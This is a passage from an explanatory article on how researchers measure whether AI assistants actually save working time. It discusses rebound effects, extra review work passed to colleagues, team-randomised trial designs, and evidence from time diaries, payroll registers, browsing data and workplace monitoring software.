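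Newer work has found a similar trade-off between reading and writing. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who began with a blank reply took a median of 34 seconds to start and 88 to write. Those who kept at least a tenth of a draft took 53 seconds to start and 74 to write. The total times, 157 and 153 seconds, did not differ significantly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. It concludes that clinicians seldom used the drafts in practice and that time savings were inconsistent, although many felt less burdened.

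### A rule for choosing the unit

Researchers should divide work time only by something the assistant cannot change. A scribe can change the number of notes, visits, messages and scheduled hours, but not the number of doctors the researchers assigned to each group or the number of days in a week, so hours per doctor per calendar week is a safe measure of total work time. A shift of fixed length is nearly as safe if researchers add the time worked after it ends and check that the number of shifts stays the same.

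| Question | Unit | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scribe speed up notes? | Minutes per note, over all notes, with or without the scribe | Notes per week |
| Do doctors get away on time? | Minutes worked after the shift, per shift | Patients per shift and shifts per month |
| Do doctors work less? | Hours per doctor per calendar week, including evenings and days off | Visits and messages per week |

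Researchers divide by scheduled hours because weekly totals vary a great deal between a doctor with two clinics a week and one with nine. They can adjust for this difference by dividing by the hours each doctor had scheduled before the scribe arrived. Because that number is fixed, the result reflects later growth in the schedule. For the doctor with 24 scheduled hours, record work outside appointments goes from 3 hours per 8 original hours to 3.03, instead of appearing to fall to 2.6. Using one divisor for the whole period also avoids the problem of very short clinic days in the Wisconsin trial.

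If a study gives only a rate per scheduled hour, readers can estimate the weekly change by adding the percentage changes in the rate and in scheduled hours. In the JAMA study, record time fell by 3.0 percent per eight scheduled hours and visits rose by 1.7 percent. If scheduled hours rose as much as visits, weekly record time fell by about 1.3 percent, not counting the time spent with the additional patients.

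### When added visits are the benefit

Many health systems would welcome a rebound of 90 percent, because patients often wait weeks for an appointment. If the 1,809 clinicians in the JAMA study each saw 0.49 more patients a week for 46 weeks, they would provide about 41,000 more visits a year, probably without working longer. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that after 30 days with a scribe, clinicians were more willing to add a patient who needed to be seen urgently. This before-and-after survey had no control group, but it suggests that patients with urgent needs have the most to gain.

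Other studies disagree about how many visits scribes add. Pearlman and colleagues found no clear increase, and neither did Providence. A study of 1,565 doctors by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) estimated 0.80 more visits a week. UCSF also supplied clinicians to the JAMA study, so those two results aren't fully independent. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found five or six more visits a month at another health network, where nearly every eligible doctor took up the scribe within 14 months.

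Billing is a less reliable sign of benefit than visits. American insurers pay doctors according to relative value units, which score each service by the work it takes. In the UCSF study, doctors with a scribe billed 5.8 percent more units on 2.8 percent more visits, so about half of the rise came from billing more per visit. Aslim and colleagues found that units rose about 20 percent, partly because of more complex visits. They argue that these visits reflect care that doctors really gave, since a scribe records more of what happens. But a fuller note can also justify a higher bill for an unchanged visit, and the UCSF study's lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is still unclear how much of the gain is additional care.

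Patients benefit from an added visit only if they needed it, and doctors benefit only if they would rather see another patient than go home. To check whether patients benefit, health systems can compare how much waiting times for appointments fall in clinics with and without scribes. To check whether doctors benefit, they can ask clinicians who decided to add the visits, and measure whether clinicians now work less in the evening.

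## Counting the work passed to colleagues

A doctor's weekly hours include all of the doctor's own work, but not the work that the doctor's notes and messages create for other people. An assistant can save its user time while making more work for colleagues, who may have longer messages to read, careless drafts to correct, and more code to review. Researchers use the term "spillover" for an effect of one person's assistant on the work of someone who does not have it.

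Suppose the housing charity gives the assistant to four analysts. Each now works 37 hours a week instead of 40 and writes 24 reports instead of 20. Their manager checks every report, and ten caseworkers each read some of them. The new reports are longer and contain more mistakes.

| Hours a week | Without the assistant | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four analysts, all their work | 160 | 148 | 12 fewer |
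| Manager, checking reports | 8 (80 reports, 6 minutes each) | 16 (96 reports, 10 minutes each) | 8 more |
| Ten caseworkers, reading reports | 20 (12 reports each, 10 minutes) | 28 (14 reports each, 12 minutes) | 8 more |
| Total | 188 | 192 | 4 more |

A trial that measured only the analysts would find a saving of three hours per person, or 7.5 percent, although the team as a whole works four hours longer. Each caseworker loses only 48 minutes a week, which few people would notice.

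The number of readers matters a great deal. A message saves time overall only if

writing time saved > number of readers × additional reading time per reader

If the assistant saves the analyst five minutes on a message to 12 colleagues, but each colleague needs 30 seconds longer to read it, the colleagues lose six minutes in total.

AI does not always make text longer. Doctors wrote 18 percent longer answers to patients when they had AI drafts, but *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that AI rewrites of human texts tended to be shorter. The rewrites' predicted reading time was slightly lower in total, though higher per word. The paper did not time actual readers, so a trial still has to measure reading time.

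### More code to review

The best evidence on spillovers comes from software, where a colleague usually has to approve each change and the system records both people's activity. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed the tool for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C. The study used difference-in-differences to compare 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors across the two groups of languages from July 2020 to July 2022.

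Projects in the endorsed languages gained 17.7 percent more lines of code and 4.3 percent more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, contributors made 2.4 percent more revisions after submitting them. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5 percent more commits (saved changes to a program). The most active quarter, the study's core developers, made 19 percent fewer commits and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests.

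The evidence for the extra reviewing is weak. The confidence interval runs from about 1 percent fewer reviews to 14 percent more. The estimated increase is also small, about ten reviews a year for a core developer who used to do 166. That can hardly explain the loss of 164 commits a year that Xu and colleagues estimate. Core developers' pull requests did not clearly fall, so some developers may have saved their work in fewer, larger commits. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, and they counted reviews without timing them. The 2021 preview of Copilot also did far less than the agents that now write whole pull requests.

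He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
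| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the figures imply that each reviewer looked at only about 1.6 times as many as before and commented on about 1.1 times as many. Reviewers approved most of the added work without comment. Recording only reviewers' hours might therefore miss much of the spillover, because people can cope with more incoming work by checking it less carefully. The share of changes the company later undid did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses defects nobody has found yet.

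In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. This is calendar time, so the increase may reflect waiting more than work. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. These figures do not separate reviewing from writing.

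Other studies suggest that AI-generated code makes more work for reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56 percent of respondents and easier for 22 percent. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those with the most complaints may have been more likely to reply.

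Open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, are more exposed because anyone can send them work. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports had taken up much of its maintainers' attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 popular projects and found that 118 had rules on AI contributions. About half of those rules required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and three quarters required human involvement. Such rules move some of the checking back to the sender, so a trial that measured only the sender's time would show a larger saving without them.

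### Workslop

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, introduced the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance", so the recipient has to correct it, redo it or ask what it means. In an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received, and that each incident took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

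All of these figures are self-reported. Stanford's Social Media Lab ran the survey with the research arm of BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching and has a commercial interest in the subject. BetterUp promotes its paid platform as a solution on the same page that describes the survey.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. At $40 an hour, $186 a month pays for about 4.7 hours, or 2.4 incidents at two hours each. If those incidents were 15.4 percent of the items a worker received, the worker would receive only about 16 items a month. Respondents probably remembered the time they spent on the worst cases, so counting two hours for every poor email would greatly exaggerate the cost.

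Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, asked a similar question at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. Of 299 employees who answered, 55 percent had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week (interval 1.2 to 2.1). The share was 73 percent among team leads and 50 percent among other staff. The survey's question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool. Technical staff who used coding agents reported a median saving of 10 hours a week, so even a generous estimate of the time recipients lose is much smaller than the time users say they save. But users tend to overestimate their savings, and recipients can only guess whether AI produced a document. They may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing and fail to notice good AI work.

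### How spillovers distort a trial

Spillovers also affect trials that weren't designed to study them. If a lottery gives the assistant to half the people in an office, the control group works alongside the users, so its hours no longer show how long people would have worked without the assistant.

| What happens in the office | Users' hours | Control group's hours | Saving the trial reports | True saving, averaged over everyone |
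|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 37 | 40 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Controls correct users' drafts | 37 | 42 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Controls borrow the assistant | 37 | 38.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Users take over some of the controls' tasks | 39 | 38 | 1 hour added | 1.5 |

When users pass work to colleagues in the control group, the trial overstates the saving, because the users' gain and the controls' loss both widen the gap between the groups. When controls borrow the assistant or hand tasks to its users, the gap shrinks, and the assistant may even appear to add work when it has reduced everyone's. Several of these effects can occur in the same office, so researchers can't correct the result without measuring them.

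The distortion also depends on how many people have the assistant. Few close colleagues had licences in Microsoft's office trial, so it can't show what happens when most members of a team send each other AI-written work.

### Randomising teams

The simplest remedy is to give the assistant to whole teams.

1. Group together people who mostly exchange work with each other. At the charity, a team would include the manager and caseworkers as well as the analysts.
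2. Record everyone's hours for several weeks, and pair teams of similar size and workload.
3. Draw lots within each pair. Everyone in one team gets access, and the other team waits.
4. Compare the average hours of all team members, including those who have no use for the assistant.

If a lottery assigns the assistant to whole teams, corrections and borrowed logins mostly stay inside a team and count towards the right group. But the trial has to be much larger, possibly with several times as many people as in an individual lottery. Members of a team share a manager and the same busy weeks, so a tenth person from one team adds far less information than a person from a new team. For the same reason, 50 teams of ten usually provide more information than ten teams of 50.

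### Varying the share of a team with access

Team lotteries show the total effect, but not who gains and who loses. To find that out, researchers can use a randomised saturation design, which *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes as a compromise between randomising individuals and randomising groups. They first draw lots to set the share of each team that gets the assistant, then draw lots again to choose which members get it. The results for the charity might look like this.

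| Share of the team with the assistant | Users' average hours | Other members' average hours | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| One quarter | 37.0 | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Three quarters | 38.5 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Everyone | 39.5 | | 39.5 |

Users in the three-quarters teams work 3.5 hours less than their colleagues, which is the saving an individual lottery would show. But those colleagues work two hours more than people in teams where nobody has the assistant. Before it buys access for everyone, the charity needs to compare the first and last rows, which show a saving of half an hour.

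This design needs even more teams, because each share requires its own set and a small team with a high share has few non-users left to measure. An employer can usually test only two or three shares. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that an ordinary individual lottery can be enough, since some people will by chance have more colleagues with access than others. That works only if the number of colleagues with access varies enough, and when there are few licences, a whole team rarely gets access by chance. Work that crosses team boundaries is a problem for both designs. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) offers a method for such cases, but researchers need to know who sends work to whom before they run the lottery.

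### Timing the recipients

Researchers who can't randomise teams can still time the people who receive the work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned whether AI-suggested code changes appeared during review. Reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 5.5 percent longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt they had to check each one, while the code's authors seemed unaffected. In a second trial, authors still saw the suggestions but reviewers had to open them, and the slowdown disappeared. A study that timed only authors would not have detected the slowdown or shown that hiding the suggestions from reviewers removed it.

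Recipients can also be people who take over the work months later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with an assistant is harder for other developers to change. He and colleagues report that the experiment found no added difficulty.

The charity could time recipients as follows.

1. Keep a list of which analysts have the assistant, but don't show it to the people who read their reports.
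2. Have the manager and caseworkers record, on randomly chosen days, the time they spend reading, correcting and asking questions about each report.
3. Compare the time per report for analysts with and without the assistant, to find out whether AI-assisted reports take longer to handle.
4. Add up each recipient's time on all incoming reports every week, since an assistant can make each report quicker to read and still double their number.

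The first three steps need few people, because the same caseworker reads reports from both groups. Each caseworker's weekly total is harder to interpret because it mixes the two groups, so the study again needs some teams with the assistant and some without to compare totals.

### When recipients use assistants too

Recipients may also save time by asking an assistant to summarise a long report or check a colleague's code. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment in which Tata 1mg, an Indian health company, tested its own AI reviewer on more than 200 engineers. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that average review time fell by 23 percent per pull request and 40 percent per line of code. But reviews at the company had been taking 82 hours on average, most of which must have been waiting. The experiment shows that engineers got their code reviewed sooner, and gives little evidence of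 how long reviewers worked.

Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' questions about AI review, 68 percent said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11 percent said it had made it slower. Yet developers who used AI for reviews were slightly more likely to report difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This is probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, but faster reviewing still had not cleared their backlog.

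Faster review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 whose projects did not. Maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with 14 percent more comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the control group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept growing. With an AI review, human-written pull requests merged slightly faster and automated ones merged more slowly. Maintainers may have adopted the tool because they expected more work, and the study did not measure how long they spent reviewing. A maintainer handling 10 percent more pull requests would have to spend about 9 percent less time on each to work the same hours as before.

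## Using time diaries, payroll records and browsing data when no trial is possible

Open-source maintainers chose whether to use GitHub's AI reviewer. Most people with an AI assistant at work also chose whether to use it, and few of them will ever take part in a trial that assigns access at random. But statistical offices, employers and software companies already hold records of how large numbers of people spend their time, and some of these records began long before anyone had an assistant. Researchers can use them to study whole weeks in ordinary jobs without asking anyone to give up a tool they rely on.

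People who take up an AI assistant may already have been busier than people who don't, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Without random assignment to remove such differences, researchers must estimate them, and each method rests on an assumption that they can test but not prove.

### Time diaries from more and less exposed occupations

The American Time Use Survey, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs every year, asks people to account for the whole previous day. For *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used diaries that 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 kept between 2004 and 2023. They left out the technology industry because they wanted to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it.

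People are less likely to exaggerate in a diary than when asked about their usual hours, but each person in this survey describes only one day, which the researchers multiply by seven. Somebody who describes a nine-hour Wednesday counts as working 63 hours a week, or zero hours if the diary covers a free Sunday. These errors cancel out over thousands of people, but researchers could learn very little from a few hundred diaries, because the average was 35.2 hours of work a week with a standard deviation of 30.4 hours.

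The survey does not record who uses AI. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared occupations by their exposure, which is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, whether or not anybody in it uses AI. For ChatGPT they took exposure scores from earlier research, in which a language model had judged which tasks ChatGPT could improve. They ranked the occupations on a scale from 1 to 100 and fitted this equation to the diaries of 2022 and 2023:

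weekly hours = β × exposure × (1 in 2023, 0 in 2022) + effects of occupation, industry, state, date and personal characteristics

This is difference-in-differences with an exposure scale in place of two groups. β is the additional change in weekly hours for each step up the scale, estimated at 0.075 hours. An occupation at the 75th percentile is 50 steps above one at the 25th, so its workers' week grew by 50 × 0.075 = 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed occupation. Their leisure shrank by 3.85 hours.

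For the full 20 years, Jiang and colleagues used a different exposure measure. They had a GPT model score how closely each occupation's tasks matched about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents.

| Years | What the researchers compared | Additional work a week at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to the 25th |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Changes after ChatGPT in more and less exposed occupations | 3.75 hours |
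| 2004–2023 | Different occupations | 2.25 hours |
| 2004–2023 | The same occupations as their exposure changed | 1.15 hours |

The 2.25-hour estimate may be partly due to a long-standing difference between occupations, since management analysts, who are highly exposed to AI, may always have worked longer than barbers, who are barely exposed. The 1.15-hour estimate avoids this problem. But the patents behind both long-run estimates include Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell with a communication system, so they reflect two decades of computing more than the effects of assistants.

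### Three reasons AI might lengthen the week

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations, and two of them do not require the worker to use an assistant at all.

One reason people may choose to work longer with AI is that employers will pay more for an hour of work if AI makes it worth more. Jiang and colleagues used a GPT model to classify each patent as helping workers or replacing them. They found that people worked 2.8 more hours a week in occupations at the 75th percentile for help from AI than in those at the 25th, and that hourly wages were also higher.

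AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. When offices closed in 2020, many companies began using software to track remote workers. Among people whose jobs could be done from home, employees in the occupations most open to AI surveillance then worked 2.2 hours a week longer, by the same comparison of percentiles. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such effect. This is a useful check, because a general change in desk work should have affected both groups.

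The last explanation is weak bargaining power. Workers who can easily find another job are better able to take some of the gain as free time. The increase in hours associated with helpful AI was 2.9 hours smaller where vacancies were plentiful relative to employment, and 0.75 hours smaller where many employers competed for the same staff.

The extra work mostly replaced relaxing, socialising and travel, while time spent on television, games and other screens did not change. Between 2022 and 2023, the increase occurred only in occupations that had averaged less than 45 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI pushed people with manageable schedules closer to their limits.

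### Exposure is not use

The 2023 estimate is too large for ChatGPT to explain convincingly. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, cite Pew surveys in which 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work by July 2023 and 20 percent by February 2024. A generous assumption is that the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If only users' hours changed, each user must have worked 3.75 ÷ 0.30 = 12.5 hours more a week. No trial of an assistant has found an increase close to that size.

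Non-users may have worked longer too, because employers expected more of everybody. But it is at least as likely that something else changed in desk jobs between 2022 and 2023, such as the return to the office after the pandemic. The equation removes changes that affected a whole state or industry, but not a change that affected office staff and not drivers in the same company. With 2022 as the only earlier year, the comparison can't show whether hours in these occupations were already diverging.

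With a few thousand usable diaries a year, a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the 3.75 hours at about two hours either way. The sample also includes unemployed people under their most recent occupation, so average hours can rise because more people have jobs. Leaving out unemployed people made little difference to the 20-year estimates.

However, the increase was larger in states where people had searched Google most for ChatGPT in December 2022, which a general recovery of office work would not obviously explain. Diaries from later years would be a much better test. If ChatGPT added nearly four hours to the week when so few people used it at work, the difference between occupations should have grown a great deal since.

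### Payroll records for 25,000 Danish workers

Researchers can use payroll records to follow the same person for years, and a survey to find out who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined the two in Denmark. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to answer questions about AI chatbots in late 2024, and about 25,000 did. They came from 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked their answers to government registers of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

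Their results show that a simple comparison of users and non-users can be misleading. In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. For users without encouragement, the difference was 4 percent. Both differences existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 2024 figures alone could have wrongly suggested that chatbots raised pay substantially.

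Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted the earlier differences between chatbot users and non-users, and allowed for users' earnings having already been rising slightly faster. They found no remaining difference. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects above 2 percent on earnings or recorded hours. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

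The null result is more credible because the same method detected a difference in another outcome. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, a trend that was absent before November 2022.

The limit of 2 percent allows a rough estimate of the rebound. The 2025 version of the study put the average time saving at about 3 percent. If users had taken all of it as time off, their recorded hours would have fallen by 3 percent, which the registers rule out. At most two thirds of the saving can have reduced recorded hours, so the rebound was at least 33 percent, assuming that users reported their savings correctly and that payroll captured the hours they worked. It could also have been 100 percent or more. In Denmark's standard 37-hour week, 2 percent is 44 minutes, so the registers can't distinguish people who leave half an hour earlier each week from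 people who stay half an hour later.

### Where Danish workers said the time went

The survey also covered changes that don't appear in payroll records. In the 2025 version, 8.4 percent of workers reported new tasks because of chatbots. In the 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard report the figure only for chatbot users. It was about 8 percent where employers had not promoted chatbots and 17 to 18 percent where they had. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

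Eighty-five percent of users said they had moved saved time to other tasks, about 30 percent said they spent more time on the task that had become faster, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some users evidently gave more than one answer, and the answers don't show how many minutes went to each use. They do suggest that task expansion was common while recorded hours did not change.

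Chatbots created new work for some people who had never used them. About 4 percent of non-users reported such work. Among teachers who were non-users, the share was 10 percent, mostly because they had to monitor their students' use of AI. This weakens the comparison between users and non-users, because non-users are meant to show what would have happened without chatbots. If chatbots added an hour of work for both groups, the difference between the groups' changes would be zero.

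Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such general effects by comparing the 11 occupations with the rest of the Danish economy. Those occupations' share of all recorded hours was about 20 percent both before and after ChatGPT. If their hours had risen by a tenth, as the American estimate might suggest, the share would have reached about 21.6 percent.

### What payroll leaves out

Payroll records can show that nobody worked longer only if employers report the hours people actually worked. For hourly staff, payroll follows the time worked fairly closely. For salaried staff, it usually lists the hours in the contract, regardless of how long the person worked that week.

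Suppose the housing analyst has a 40-hour contract with an unpaid hour for lunch each day, and the assistant saves three hours a week. The table gives the weekly hours that three kinds of record would show, depending on how the analyst spends the three hours.

| What the analyst does | Payroll | Full time diary | First to last click, added up over the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home earlier without telling anyone | 40 | 37 | 42 |
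| Takes longer breaks | 40 | 37 | 45 |
| Fills the time with new tasks | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Takes on more new tasks and works three unpaid evening hours | 40 | 43 | 48 or more |
| Changes to a 37-hour contract | 37 | 37 | 42 |

Payroll records show the same 40 hours in four of the five cases. The Danish registers are therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not change people's contracts or paid overtime by much, but weak evidence about slack and unpaid evening work. An ordinary time diary would distinguish most of the cases, although people may not write down a five-minute break. In browsing data, the time between the first and last click doesn't separate breaks from new tasks, and in the evening it may include dinner.

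Humlum and Vestergaard describe work as reorganising with little visible change, and they say that recorded hours miss much of it. Researchers could address this cheaply by asking a few thousand of the survey's respondents to keep a diary for two or three days, then checking whether the difference between actual and recorded hours is larger for chatbot users than for others.

### Slack at work

In a Korean survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh of the Bank of Korea tried to measure leisure on the job directly. In May and June 2025, they asked 5,512 workers for their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and took the difference as leisure. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, AI raised leisure's share of time at work by 1.3 percentage points.

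The survey also asked users to rate their present output on each task, where 100 was their output before AI. People who saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

Their own figures support a weaker claim. Suppose a user spends 40 hours a week at work and is active for 36 of them. The average saving of 3.8 percent is 82 minutes of active work a week, while 1.3 percent of 40 hours is 31 minutes of additional leisure, a little over a third of the saving. The other 51 minutes must have gone into other work or going home earlier, unless people's answers to the two questions don't match. If they all went into other work, the rebound was about 62 percent.

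The near-zero correlation is also inconclusive. If every user produced 10 percent more, regardless of time saved, there would be no correlation even though output had grown. The correlation would also be low if people reported either quantity carelessly, and workers are known to misjudge how much time AI saves them. The survey has no measurements from before AI, so it relies on people's memory for both the hours and the comparison.

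More slack should make work feel easier. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. That doesn't rule out half an hour of extra leisure a week, which few people would notice.

### Browsing at home

Saved time might also show up after work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied browsing on home computers using data from Comscore, which gives people free software and similar rewards for letting it record their browsing. The full data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to sort about 160,000 websites into productive sites, such as education, job search and shopping, and leisure sites, such as games and social media. Sites that people use for both, such as YouTube, went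 into a mixed group.

By the end of 2024, 16.3 percent of the households had opened ChatGPT on these computers. Comparing them with the rest would have the same problem as the Danish earnings. A household may start using ChatGPT because a child has begun college, which changes its browsing anyway. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt a tool but has no other connection with the outcome.

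Their instrument was the household's browsing in 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed. They calculated how much of it had gone to sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Households with a share one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by December 2024. The effect of adoption is then

effect of adopting ChatGPT = difference in outcome linked to 2021 browsing ÷ difference in adoption linked to 2021 browsing

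Microsoft's researchers used the same division to get from the effect of a Copilot licence to the effect on Copilot users, but in their study a lottery decided who got a licence. The researchers using browsing data have to assume that households with different browsing habits in 2021 would otherwise have changed in the same way.

One study of browsing data estimates that ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, or a factor of about 4.5. Leisure's share of browsing time rose by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change.

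The first figure is large mainly because of the division. A difference of 2.5 percentage points in adoption and an effect of 150 log points imply that leisure browsing grew only about 4 percent more in the more exposed households than in the others. Dividing by 0.025 multiplies this difference, and any error in it, by 40. If leisure browsing in the more exposed households had grown just 1 percent more for some unrelated reason, that alone would produce an estimate that ChatGPT raised it by almost 50 percent.

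The end of online lessons could also have changed households' browsing. Many pupils had lessons online in 2021, so education sites made up a large share of their households' browsing. By 2024 some of these pupils may have left school and been playing games on the same computer. Blank and colleagues adjusted for income, age, region and the broad mix of sites each household visited, which should remove part of this effect. Productive browsing also held steady, but it would probably have fallen if the end of online lessons had been the main change.

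Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that ChatGPT freed any time. Productive browsing took as long as before, so the additional leisure browsing must have replaced something outside the data, such as television, sleep, browsing on a phone or paid work. Someone who now watches videos on a laptop instead of a phone has gained no leisure.

Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76 to 176 percent more efficient. Their estimate comes from a model of how households divide their time, calibrated using changes in browsing when it rains. If households became that much more efficient but spent just as long on productive tasks, the rebound was 100 percent, meaning that they used all the time they saved to do more of those tasks. For example, households may have researched more holidays or compared more prices.

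### Longer days and shorter days from the same company

The easiest data to collect come from software that employers already use to monitor staff. ActivTrak, which sells such software, compared 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September, and announced the result in late October 2026 in *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used AI, while non-users' workdays averaged 7.6 hours.

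These figures are spans, which may include time when nobody was working. The comparison is also raw, as Tech Times UK points out, so people with long days may be more likely to use AI. In an invented example, an office has 100 workers and an assistant that has no effect on hours. Half of them work 9 hours a day and half work 7.5. The busier workers have more to gain, so 40 of them take up the assistant, compared with 10 of the others. Users then average 8.7 hours a day and non-users 7.8.

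| | Work 9 hours | Work 7.5 hours | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 users | 40 | 10 | 8.7 hours |
| 50 non-users | 10 | 40 | 7.8 hours |

Users appear to work 54 minutes longer, although the assistant changed nobody's day.

The way ActivTrak grouped users could add to the difference, because a longer workday can move somebody into a heavier-use group. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI in at least five sessions, and regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes. If everybody used AI for five minutes in every hour, somebody with a 7.6-hour day would reach 38 minutes and count as a regular user, while somebody with a 9.1-hour day would reach 45.5 minutes and could count as a heavy one.

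ActivTrak's other published figures make it doubtful that more AI use means a longer day. Heavy users did 18 more minutes of after-hours work than non-users, but the share of their day outside scheduled hours was nearly the same, at 32.3 percent against 31.9. Non-users worked 7.6 hours a day, so their share comes to 2.42 hours. Adding 18 minutes gives 2.72 hours for heavy users, which is 32.3 percent of a day of about 8.4 hours. If ActivTrak calculated these figures in the same way, heavy users had the shortest days of any AI users, and the people with 9.1-hour days used AI less.

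A few months earlier, the same company, ActivTrak, had drawn the opposite conclusion from a larger group. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) covered 120,620 employees over three quarters. The 2 percent who used AI most deeply had workdays of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users, which Altemus presented as evidence that deep integration "drives shorter workdays." Both figures are below the 7.6 hours of the non-users in the autumn analysis, so the company must have measured the day differently or chosen different employees.

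Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*, used data on the same 120,620 employees to argue that moderate use is enough for most people, because moderate users most often had what the company considers a healthy level of activity. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) had reported in March that the average workday shrank by 2 percent while AI use rose sharply. These figures may all be accurate, but none of them separates the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it a lot, a little or not at all.

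Altemus also notes that AI users had about 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, and that this difference stayed the same for three quarters. She takes this as proof that the gains last, but a difference that existed before anyone used AI would be just as steady, as the Danish earnings were.

Because ActivTrak followed the same people over time, it could improve its analysis by using difference-in-differences to compare those who started using AI in the second quarter with those who still didn't use it. A year or two of earlier records would show whether the two groups had been following similar trends, although people who take up AI because a big project has just begun would still distort the result.

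### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Whose time, and when | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
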